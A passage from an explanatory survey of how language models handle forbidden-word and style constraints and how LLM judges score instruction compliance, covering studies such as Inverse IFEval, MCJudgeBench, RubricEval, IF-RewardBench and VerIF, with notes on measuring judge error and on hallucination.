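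Rana then estimated how likely Qwen2.5-7B would be to produce the forbidden word if it stopped after any given one of its 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. In high-pressure prompts without the ban, it then rose almost identically in the two groups. With the ban, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell in successes, but kept rising in failures.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at the current position. Both add to or subtract from a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In the last layer, for high-pressure prompts under the ban, the feed-forward part added 9.7 to the forbidden word's score in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The feed-forward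 part accounted for most of the difference between successes and failures.

These are correlations, so Rana also intervened on 250 prompts. During a run with the ban, the experiment replaced the model's internal state at the answer position with the state from a run without it. Replacing the state before layer 18 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Replacing it at later layers raised the probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. The largest rise came at the last layer, but it was guaranteed because replacing the final state restores the original answer. The experiment shows that the ban's effect reaches the answer position only in the last ten layers.

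The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain the failures. The first version of Rana's paper classified failures without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes, and the revised version corrects this.

### Does naming a word make a model say it?

Users sometimes advise against telling a model which word to avoid, on the theory that naming the word makes the model more likely to use it. Rana's results support this only for a minority of prompts. The ban raised the word's probability in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts (27% of failures and 13% of successes) and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other 84%. The model failed on about 41% of the prompts where the probability rose, compared with 22% of the rest.

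Naming the word is therefore a risk, but it isn't the usual reason for failure. It may matter most at low pressure, because the ban can introduce an answer that the model would not otherwise have produced. Rana suggests bans that don't name the word, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but does not test them. They would not help when the model is already likely to say the word and the ban is too weak to prevent it.

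In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models become more likely to output a word after being told not to mention it. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people who were told not to think of a white bear found it harder to stop thinking of one. Mann and colleagues gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. For most models, this probability was higher soon after the instruction than after the longest texts.

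However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban. A word may be more likely simply because it has just appeared in the prompt, and the main results compare short gaps with long ones, not prompts with and without a ban. One of the larger models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no effect. Mann and colleagues also measured only probabilities, so their results don't show that models used the forbidden words more often in finished text.

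### Traces of a forbidden subject

A model can avoid a word and still write about things closely related to it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a kitchen described without the word "knife" but with cutting boards and chopping. To test for this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts on 17 concepts, each in several versions. For the concept "white bear", one version added "Do not mention white bear" to a prompt such as "Describe an arctic environment", another asked the model to include the white bear, and another banned something unrelated, such as flowers. They measured how close each output was in meaning to the concept.

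| Instruction | Outputs naming the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include the concept | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention the concept | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 12.3% | 0.299 |

In matched pairs, outputs under the ban had an average similarity to the concept of 0.285, compared with 0.273 for outputs with no added instruction. The average difference was 0.23 times the standard deviation of the differences (*d* = 0.23). If the differences follow a normal distribution, the output under the ban would be closer to the concept in about 59 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Asking for the concept outright changed similarity about ten times as much.

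Even this small effect may not come from forbidding the concept. Outputs were slightly closer to the white bear when the prompt banned flowers than when it banned the white bear (*d* = −0.26 for the white bear ban relative to the flower ban). Adding any ban may change how the model writes, for example by making it follow the scene more closely.

The 0% figure may be too low, because Ramnauth and Scassellati say they excluded outputs naming the concept from their analyses of the ban. Their results cover 375 outputs with the ban and 408 without it. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the true rate would be 8.1%, not much below the 10.0% without a ban. They also found that information about the forbidden concept was still detectable inside the model, but less strongly than when the prompt asked for the concept. They therefore don't claim that a ban makes a concept more active than an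 ordinary mention does.

Mentioning chopping boards would be a fault only if the request was to avoid the subject altogether, not to evoke it without naming it.

### Habits from training

Some constraints are difficult because they go against the way a model normally writes. Developers train models on examples of good answers, which tend to be correct, well organised and free of typing errors. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight conventions in such training data and tests models with instructions that reverse them. Judge models score the answers, instead of the program checks used in IFEval. After Zhang and colleagues chose a judge and prompt for each type of instruction, the verdicts agreed with human-verified scores 98% of the time.

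The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. An earlier version of *Inverse IFEval* (2025) gives an example of each type. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without several paragraphs, a numbered list or a bulleted list. Another asks why we stop at red lights, in three sentences containing one, two and three typing errors. These are some of the English scores:

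| Model | All eight types | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberate errors in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 30.4 | 76.4 | 16.0 | 14.0 |

A trained habit isn't always hard to break. Even the lowest-scoring model usually left out code comments when told to, perhaps because users often ask for this. Formatting was harder for every model in the table. With only 41 English questions of that type, the difference between Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4.1 means little, but the gap between GPT-5 and the small Qwen model is too large to be chance.

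Models that reason before answering did better. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 54.2 in English. The version without reasoning scored 40.3 and ranked at least eight places lower on Inverse IFEval than on IFEval. When Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in Doubao-Seed-1.6, it scored highest with reasoning on. They suggest that reasoning lets a model draft an answer and correct it before replying. In their Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b avoided forbidden words more often with reasoning.

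The overall score reflects more than habit. The type with some of the lowest scores presents multiple-choice questions in which every option is wrong, and doesn't tell the model to point this out. A model that picks an option has missed a mistake in the question, not disobeyed an instruction. The typing-error example also requires the model to count errors exactly. To isolate the effect of habit, Zhang and colleagues would need to compare these instructions with equally complicated ones that follow the usual conventions.

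### The em dash

The em dash, a long dash that sets off part of a sentence, offers a simpler test because a program can count it. ChatGPT was known for overusing it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes*, used to continue even when users told it to stop. On 14 November 2025, in a post reproduced by Digital Trends, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT now followed this request if users put it in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. In its own post, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI claimed only that ChatGPT was "better" at avoiding the dash when told to. Gizmodo noted that ChatGPT's default writing hadn't changed, and that some users still got em dashes despite the instruction.

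Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured the habit directly. Several models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, with no restriction, with a ban on formatting such as headings and lists, and with an additional ban on em dashes. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Restriction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
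| No formatting | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No formatting or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

The ban reduced GPT-4.1's em dash rate by two-thirds, but that still left 3.86 per essay. If the dashes occurred independently at that rate, only about 2% of essays would have none. How often a model normally does something doesn't fully predict how well it can stop. DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6 used the dash about equally often without restrictions, but only Claude eliminated it when told to.

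GPT-5.4 used no em dashes under the ban, but this is weaker evidence that it followed the instruction because it rarely used them anyway. The result does suggest that developers can make a ban easier to follow by making a model less likely to use the dash by default. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes even without a ban. Freeburg attributes such differences mainly to training after the initial stage of learning to predict text, although the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the companies' other choices.

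Banning em dashes was less effective for GPT-4.1 in longer essays. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words, the model used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 under the ban. Claude Opus 4.6 still used none under the ban. These essays covered only three topics, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### From one-word answers to poems

Rana's percentages don't transfer directly to creative writing. In the one-word task, the forbidden word is the expected answer, so a model that obeys may have to give a wrong or strange answer. A poet told not to write "winter" can describe ice on a bucket instead, so the ban should be easier to follow.

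A poem has many more places for a forbidden word to appear than a one-word answer does. Suppose a poem has 20 places where the word would fit, and the model uses it 1% of the time at each one. If these choices are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For a story with 100 such places, the chance is about 63%.

Current frontier models may also be much better at obeying bans than Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both recent when Freeburg tested them, avoided the em dash completely. But avoiding one well-known punctuation mark doesn't show that a model can avoid the central word of a poem. None of these studies measured how violations rise with semantic pressure in a frontier model writing long creative text. Likely words are probably harder to avoid there too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

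### Sorting prompts by pressure

Because pressure affects the violation rate, a model's overall score depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model breaks 5% of low-pressure bans and 44% of high-pressure ones. Its violation rate would be 12.8% on a test with 80% low-pressure prompts and 36.2% on a test with 80% high-pressure prompts. The second rate is almost three times the first, even though the model's behavior is the same.

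To avoid this, the designer can sort the prompts into groups by pressure and report a violation rate for each group. For longer texts, the designer can measure pressure with the baseline rate from a forbidden-subject test, which doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. With 50 baseline poems for each task, the designer might sort words into those that appear in under 20% of poems, 20% to 80%, and over 80%.

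Models differ in how often they use a word when it isn't forbidden, so each model needs its own baseline. If "winter" appears in 90% of one model's winter poems without the ban and 30% of another's, the ban is a harder test for the first model. Comparing the models only on words they use about equally often is fairer, although it may leave fewer prompts.

The forbidden words should also include some that the model uses habitually, whatever the subject. "Light" is a good candidate, since every model in Matthews and Hamilton's study used it often. In a poem about jealousy, an evaluator could forbid "light" to test whether the model can break a habit, as well as "jealousy" to test whether it can avoid the obvious word for the subject.

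Two further prompts can help explain the violations. One bans an unrelated word, such as "flower" in a winter poem, to show how adding any ban changes the writing. The other replaces "without using the word 'winter'" with "without naming the season", to measure the effect of naming the word. The rest of the prompt must then avoid the word too, so it could ask for a poem about the months when the lake freezes instead of "a poem about winter".

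## Language models as judges of compliance

Language model judges can check criteria that a program can't, such as whether a poem is about winter, but they make mistakes. An evaluator needs to know how often they make mistakes, and what kinds, before relying on their verdicts.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the original request, the output, either one criterion or the whole checklist, and instructions for deciding. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) told their judges to assess each constraint independently and not to reward fluent writing that violated one. The judge answered "yes" if the output clearly met the constraint, "no" if it clearly violated it, and "partial" if it met it only in part. Many evaluators allow only "yes" and "no", and some have the judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

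The evaluator then averages the verdicts, as DRFR does, or passes an output only if it meets every criterion, as in IFEval's prompt-level accuracy. Requiring every criterion compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of compliant outputs on each of ten criteria, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of fully compliant outputs will pass (0.95¹⁰).

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this rule on reports about simulated computer systems. They had planted security weaknesses in the systems, so they knew which reports were correct. With a checklist written by a model, the judge passed 5.6% of the correct reports when every criterion had to be met, and 69.4% when a report could fail one. But an evaluator who allows one failure will also pass any output whose only violation shows up in a single criterion.

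The main problem here was the model-written checklists rather than the judge. Nearly every model-written criterion that failed a correct report required something the task did not, such as advice on fixing the weakness. With hand-written checklists, three judges passed between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports, so a judge that seems too strict may be applying a bad checklist.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

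A good model's outputs meet most of their criteria, so a judge can be right most of the time by approving everything. Suppose people find that 90 of 100 poems meet the criterion "Is it about winter?" A judge that approves all 100 is 90% accurate but misses all 10 violations.

Balanced accuracy measures performance on each group separately and averages the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria judged met + share of violated criteria judged violated)

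The judge that always says yes gets ½ × (100% + 0%), or 50%, which is also what a coin flip would get.

Macro-F1 starts with a score for each label:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the label / (times the judge gave it + times it was the gold label)

A judge's F1 score for a label is high only if the judge gives the label to most cases that deserve it and rarely to others. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, with each label counting equally, however rare.

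| 100 poems, 90 of them about winter | Always says yes | Passes 81 of the 90 and fails 8 of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The judge in the right-hand column is slightly less accurate but much more useful. Its macro-F1 also shows a weakness that balanced accuracy hides. Nine of its 17 "no" verdicts are false alarms, so its F1 for "no" is only 0.59.

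Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction when evaluators test a judge mostly on outputs with planted faults. In Asgari and colleagues' example, the model-written checklist above led the judge to fail 98.6% of flawed reports but also 94.4% of correct ones. The judge's accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of reports were flawed, but only 52% on an evenly split set.

### MCJudgeBench

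Lee and colleagues built MCJudgeBench to test how well language models judge individual constraints. They took 141 instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench and had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, respond to them, because a stronger model would have broken too few constraints. People labelled the 653 constraints. Three annotators independently labelled those in a tenth of the instructions, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.88.

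The labels are 555 "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, which means it labeled about five more constraints correctly. Eight of the eleven judge configurations scored below 85.0%.

The table shows some of the results. The figures for the always-yes judge were calculated from the label counts. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed when nothing relevant had changed.

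| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed over five runs | Changed with the prompt's layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
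| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1, but it labelled about 14 fewer constraints correctly than the always-yes judge would have. This means it mislabelled about 14 more met constraints than the number of "no" and "partial" cases it got right. An evaluator looking for failures might accept this trade-off, but the judge understates the overall rate of compliance.

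#### Partial compliance

Lee and colleagues analysed representative judges by label and found that all of them were best at recognising "yes" and by far the worst at recognising "partial". When a constraint was partly met, most judges chose "yes" more often than "partial". A judge might therefore give full credit to a poem that names a colour in only seven of its eight lines when the instruction was to name one in every line.

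With only 33 partial cases, each one changes a judge's accuracy on this label by three percentage points, so small differences between judges mean little. People also find borderline cases hard to label. When a criterion has parts that can be counted, the evaluator can avoid this difficulty by asking for a count, such as how many lines name a colour, and deciding beforehand what number is enough.

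#### Unstable verdicts

Lee and colleagues asked each judge about the same output five times, with the randomness that chat systems normally use when choosing words. The fourth column of the table gives the share of constraints that did not get the same label all five times. That share was 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, although any two of its runs differed on only 7.4%.

They then set the randomness as low as possible and changed only the prompt's layout, by reordering the constraints, listing them in another format, or moving sections of the prompt around. Even the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 2.9% of its verdicts. Llama 3.2 3B changed 10.5%, or 27.6% if replies that didn't follow the required format count as changes.

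Rewording or rearranging the output affected most judges less. People had checked that each new version met and broke the same constraints as the original, yet judges changed between 3.6% and 7.5% of their verdicts.

Layout changes usually corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. A model's average score over hundreds of outputs may therefore barely change even if many individual verdicts do. This is tolerable in a large comparison, but not when a single verdict decides which output a user sees.

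Stability is also separate from correctness, since a judge that always answers yes is perfectly stable even when it is wrong. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges tested with and without it, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 much less stable from run to run.

### RubricEval and its hard cases

Judges agree with one another on most criteria, so a random sample may contain few cases that separate good judges from bad ones. In Pan, Lin and colleagues' *RUBRICEVAL* (2026), the solution was to look for disagreement. They collected 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked for existing tests, had nine open models respond to the instructions, and filtered the cases in three stages:

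1. Four judges assessed each output against its whole checklist. Criteria on which all four agreed were too easy, so Pan and colleagues discarded them.
2. The same judges assessed the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the case joined the easy subset with their shared verdict as its label.
3. For the cases still in dispute, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons. If these two agreed, the case joined the hard subset with their verdict as its label. If they didn't, it was dropped.

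This produced 3,486 verdicts, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard. GPT-4o, the judge in many earlier tests of instruction following, had a balanced accuracy of 55.97% on the hard subset, barely above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, GPT-5.1 72.28%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.04% and o3 84.81%.

These figures don't show how often the judges err on ordinary criteria. The hard subset contains only about 7% of the criteria that Pan and colleagues started with, chosen because four judges had disagreed about them twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those four judges, and at least one of them must have been wrong on each criterion, so a low score for Claude was more likely. GPT-4o scored 84.41% on the easy subset, which also excludes the criteria on which the four judges had agreed immediately.

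The 84.81% score for o3 needs a different caution because o3 had already endorsed every label in the hard subset. The score therefore measures how often it reached the same verdict without seeing the other judges' reasons. DeepSeek-R1 had also endorsed these labels, but it scored only 73.55% when tested alone.

Some of the labels are probably wrong as well. When two people checked a sample of 160 from both subsets, they agreed with 85.0% of the labels (kappa 0.70). A judge that always agreed with those two people would therefore score only about 85% on such a sample.

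Judges do much better when people set all the labels and the criteria are clear. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected human labels for 2,458 verdicts on research reports and on logs of models writing software. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, where people averaged 94.5%, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the logs, where people averaged 90.5%. But Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that called for subjective preference or combined several conditions. A checklist for a poem is likely to contain such criteria, so a judge may not come as close to human performance there.

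### One criterion at a time or the whole checklist

Checking eight criteria takes eight calls to the judge if the evaluator sends each one separately, and one call if the evaluator sends them together. Pan and colleagues used a sample of their easy and hard cases to test whether the extra calls improve the verdicts. For these results, the judge wrote its reasons before giving a verdict.

| Balanced accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
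|---|---|---|
| One criterion at a time | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Whole checklist | 69.9% | 70.4% |

Giving reasons mattered about as much. Without them, GPT-4.1's score fell to 75.5% when the model judged one criterion at a time and to 63.4% when it judged the whole checklist.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge checking many criteria at once is more likely to neglect some of them. That is plausible, but the way they built the test exaggerates the difference between checking criteria together and checking them one at a time. The easy cases are ones on which judges disagreed when they read the whole checklist but agreed when they took one criterion at a time, and the verdict they agreed on became the gold label. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so the test partly compares it with its own earlier verdicts. On the easy cases, it scored 95.7% one criterion at a time and 79.8% with the whole checklist.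 On the hard cases, which other models labelled, it scored 63.2% and 59.0%, a gap of only about four points. Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in the labelling, had a gap of 10.8 points on the easy cases and 5.2 on the hard ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compare judges using only labels from earlier human ratings. They tested the judges on 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, where the outputs included student essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Their main conclusions held whether the judges assessed one criterion at a time or a whole checklist. They also note that using a separate request for each criterion raises the cost by much less than the number of criteria would suggest.

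Judging one criterion at a time is still the safer default for a short creative request, because splitting a checklist of four takes little extra work and prevents a strong impression on one criterion from influencing the next. The exception is a criterion that depends on another. A judge that sees only "Does the summary capture the overall sentiment?" may have no clear way to answer if there is no summary, so the prompt has to specify how to score that case.

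### A second judge is not an independent check

An evaluator who doubts one judge might add another and trust the verdicts they agree on. This works well if the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of yes/no verdicts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that different judges often make the same errors. They compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors.

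On criteria that require a rating, the judges also agreed with one another more than with people. For essays by English learners, agreement on a kappa-like scale averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that human raters may follow conventions that aren't in the criteria. Whatever the cause, agreement among judges is weak evidence that their ratings are correct.

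Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same judge reduces random variation in its verdicts, but does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Choosing the better of two outputs

Many evaluators use judges to compare outputs rather than check each one separately, especially when they want to train a model on the better ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed early on how this can fail. Its test, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of outputs in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

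In 100 of the pairs, adapted from existing collections, GPT-4 chose correctly 93.5% of the time. The other 319 were designed to mislead the judge. For many of them, Zeng and colleagues paired a weak model's response to the real instruction with a stronger writer's response to a similar but different one. The second response was often better written, but it did the wrong task. GPT-4's accuracy on the 319 pairs fell to 73.1%, while the experts who checked a sample of the test agreed with one another 94% of the time. Adding a few rules to the prompt, such as prioritizing following the instruction, raised GPT-4's accuracy to 80.8%.

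Some of the weaker judges scored below chance on LLMBar's traps, but Zeng and colleagues had kept only pairs that misled ChatGPT in at least half of its attempts. Newer judges do much better on LLMBar, so it no longer distinguishes well between them. The risk still matters in creative writing, where a judge may prefer a beautiful poem about autumn to a plain one about winter when the prompt asked for winter.

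#### Ranking several outputs

Asking a judge to choose between two outputs reveals little about whether it can rank eight. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. All the responses to one instruction came from the same model, which kept differences in writing style small. For most instructions, two people labelled whether each response met each constraint, and a third checked samples and settled disagreements. Where a constraint came with a program check, the label was the result of that check.

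Wen and colleagues ranked one response above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. Suppose one winter poem has eight lines but uses the word "winter", while another avoids the word but has nine lines. Neither ranks higher under this rule, because choosing between them would require deciding which constraint matters more.

The judge's ranking was based on the share of constraints it marked as met in each response. Wen and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if every pair is reversed.

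| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, violated constraints | Ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.609 would mean that about 80% of pairs were in the right order, and a tau of 0.755 would mean about 88%. DeepSeek-V3.2 is almost as good as people at recognising when a constraint is met, but much worse at recognising when one is violated. Ranking depends on the violations because they distinguish one response from another.

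Judges did worse without the checklist. When Gemini 3 Flash compared whole responses, its tau fell from 0.572 to 0.513, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.395 to 0.288. None of the specialised reward models reached 0.2. Wen and colleagues suggest that judges without a checklist struggle to pick the constraints out of a long instruction.

Judges did better on constraints involving numbers and format than on those involving style or fitting a described situation, where they fell furthest behind people. Responses from stronger models were harder to judge, probably because they contained fewer and subtler faults. A judge may therefore become less accurate as the models it evaluates improve.

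A majority vote over five runs raised the tau of one judge, GLM-4.6, from 0.422 to 0.484, and more runs did not raise it further. Turning off the judge's reasoning lowered its tau to 0.284.

### What to leave to a program

One instruction in MCJudgeBench asks for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e". The response was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The instruction has three criteria, and each suits a different checker.

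| Criterion | Gold label | Best checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Does it avoid the letter "e"? | No | A program, which finds four of them |
| Does it have exactly two sentences? | Yes | A program, if the text has no abbreviations or unusual punctuation |
| Is it grammatical, with real words? | Yes | A judge |

A judge also receives text as tokens, so it has the same trouble with letters as the model that wrote the sentences. But no short program can reliably check whether a sentence is grammatical.

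*VerIF* tested this division of labour on pairs of responses in which one violates a constraint. The constraints were either countable (length, format and keywords) or about style and content. The table shows the share of pairs in which each method picked the better response.

| Method | Countable | Style and content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| A judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
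| Programs for countable constraints, judge for the rest | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Some figures are far below 50%, presumably because a method got no credit when it couldn't tell the two responses apart. The judge was particularly weak on keywords and length, which are the easiest constraints to check with code.

The study then trained the same model using different checkers to supply the reward. Multi-IF tests instructions given over several turns of a conversation, and CFBench covers many kinds of constraint.

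| Checker used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs for countable constraints, judge for the rest | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for style and content, nothing for the rest | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs for countable constraints, nothing for the rest | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

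Training with only programs to check compliance made the model worse on CFBench. About 78% of the constraints in the training data concerned style or content, so the programs did not check most of each request. Replacing the judge with programs for just the countable constraints improved every score by two or three points. These gains are small and might change in another training run, but the programs also save time. In one setup, waiting for the judge took up about 80% of each training step.

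The judge's ability made a larger difference. When the judge used alongside the programs was replaced with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.9. In this experiment the judge had to decide in a single pass whether the response met all the style and content constraints, which may have made reasoning more important.

### Validating a judge before use

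Published scores come from other criteria and outputs, so an evaluator needs to test the judge on their own task. The following procedure uses the criterion "Is the poem about winter?"

Two people independently label about 100 poems by the models being compared. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is low, the criterion needs rewriting, because a judge can't be shown to be right about a question people disagree about. The labelers then discuss their remaining disagreements and settle on gold labels.

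**Evaluators can test the judge with outputs that break the rules on purpose.** When asked for poems about winter, a strong model may write only two or three that aren't about winter, which is too few to measure how often the judge misses a violation. The evaluator can add 60 more violations, including poems about autumn, poems about grief that mention snow once, and fluent prose about winter that the judge might accept even though it isn't a poem. Some should be better written than the compliant poems, to test whether good writing misleads the judge. If the judge catches all 60, its true miss rate is probably below 5%, because a judge that missed 5% of violations would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time.

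The evaluator should report results for these outputs separately from results for the models' own failures, which may be harder to spot. A few dull but compliant poems are also useful for testing whether the judge marks down weak writing.

The judge assesses each poem five times with the settings planned for the real evaluation, then assesses it again with the checklist in a different order and format. If many verdicts change between runs, a majority vote will help. If they change with the order, the evaluator can send the judge one criterion at a time.

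The two important error rates to report are the share of compliant poems that the judge fails and the share of violating poems that it passes. If the judge can also answer "partial", the evaluator needs a table showing how often the judge gave each label to compliant and to violating poems.

Asgari and colleagues offer a way to find which criteria lead a judge to fail compliant poems when a poem must meet every criterion to pass. When the judge wrongly fails a poem on *k* criteria, each of those criteria gets 1/*k* of a point, so two criteria would get half a point each. This share equals the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among those who contributed to it. The criterion with the most points across all poems is the one to examine first.

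The evaluator should then correct the criterion by hand and test it on newly labelled poems. Asking a model to improve the checklist is risky without such a test. When a model revised Asgari and colleagues' hand-written checklists, it added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

**Work out what the errors do to the scores.** If a model's true compliance rate is *p*, and the judge passes a share *s* of compliant outputs and a share *f* of violating ones, then

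measured rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the judge passes 95% of compliant poems and 30% of violating ones. A model that complies 80% of the time will score 82%, and one that complies 50% of the time will score 62.5%. The 30-point difference between them shrinks to 19.5 points, and the weaker model looks much better than it is. An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can solve the equation for *p*, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for both models. The human labels should therefore cover enough poems from each model to check this.

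## Invented facts in creative and open-ended text

A model can follow every instruction in a request and still hallucinate, which means presenting content as true, or as given in a source, when it is neither. Evaluators often test for hallucination and instruction following together, partly because a person who has read an output can judge both at once, and partly because the same mistake can be a failure of both kinds. If a user asks for a summary that uses only the facts in an article, an added fact is a hallucination and also breaks the instruction.

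Many mistakes are of only one kind, as in the travel-guide sentences about Norway. A talking cat in a bedtime story is neither kind of mistake, because the request allows it. A test that can't distinguish this licensed invention from a mistake will mark down good fiction.

### How InstructGPT's labellers separated the two

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark hallucinations and broken constraints separately. They report a hallucination rate only for closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, where the output should contain nothing that isn't in the input. InstructGPT made up information on these tasks 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also met explicit constraints more often and attempted the wrong task less often.

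Hallucination and disobedience may be separate weaknesses, even though all of these improved together. The training rewarded whatever the labellers preferred, so if they disliked both faults, it could have reduced each one separately. The 21% figure is also weak evidence about creative writing. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a given text made up only about 9% of the prompts in the data.

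The labellers' instructions cover invention in open-ended requests. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the output shouldn't claim that the user is busy now but free next weekend, because the user never said so. If the request is "Write an email to Socrates", the model can safely make up a context. Neither request mentions invention, so the labeller has to infer what the user would accept from each request's purpose, considering, for example, that the polite reply will go to a real person who may act on it.

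### Is breaking an instruction a hallucination?

Earlier research on tasks such as summarising distinguished intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) considered this distinction too narrow for models that answer all kinds of questions. They divided hallucination into problems of factuality and faithfulness, and counted failure to follow instructions as a faithfulness problem.

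| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The output contradicts known facts | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | The output contains facts that nothing supports | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |
| Faithfulness | The output departs from the instruction | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers the question |
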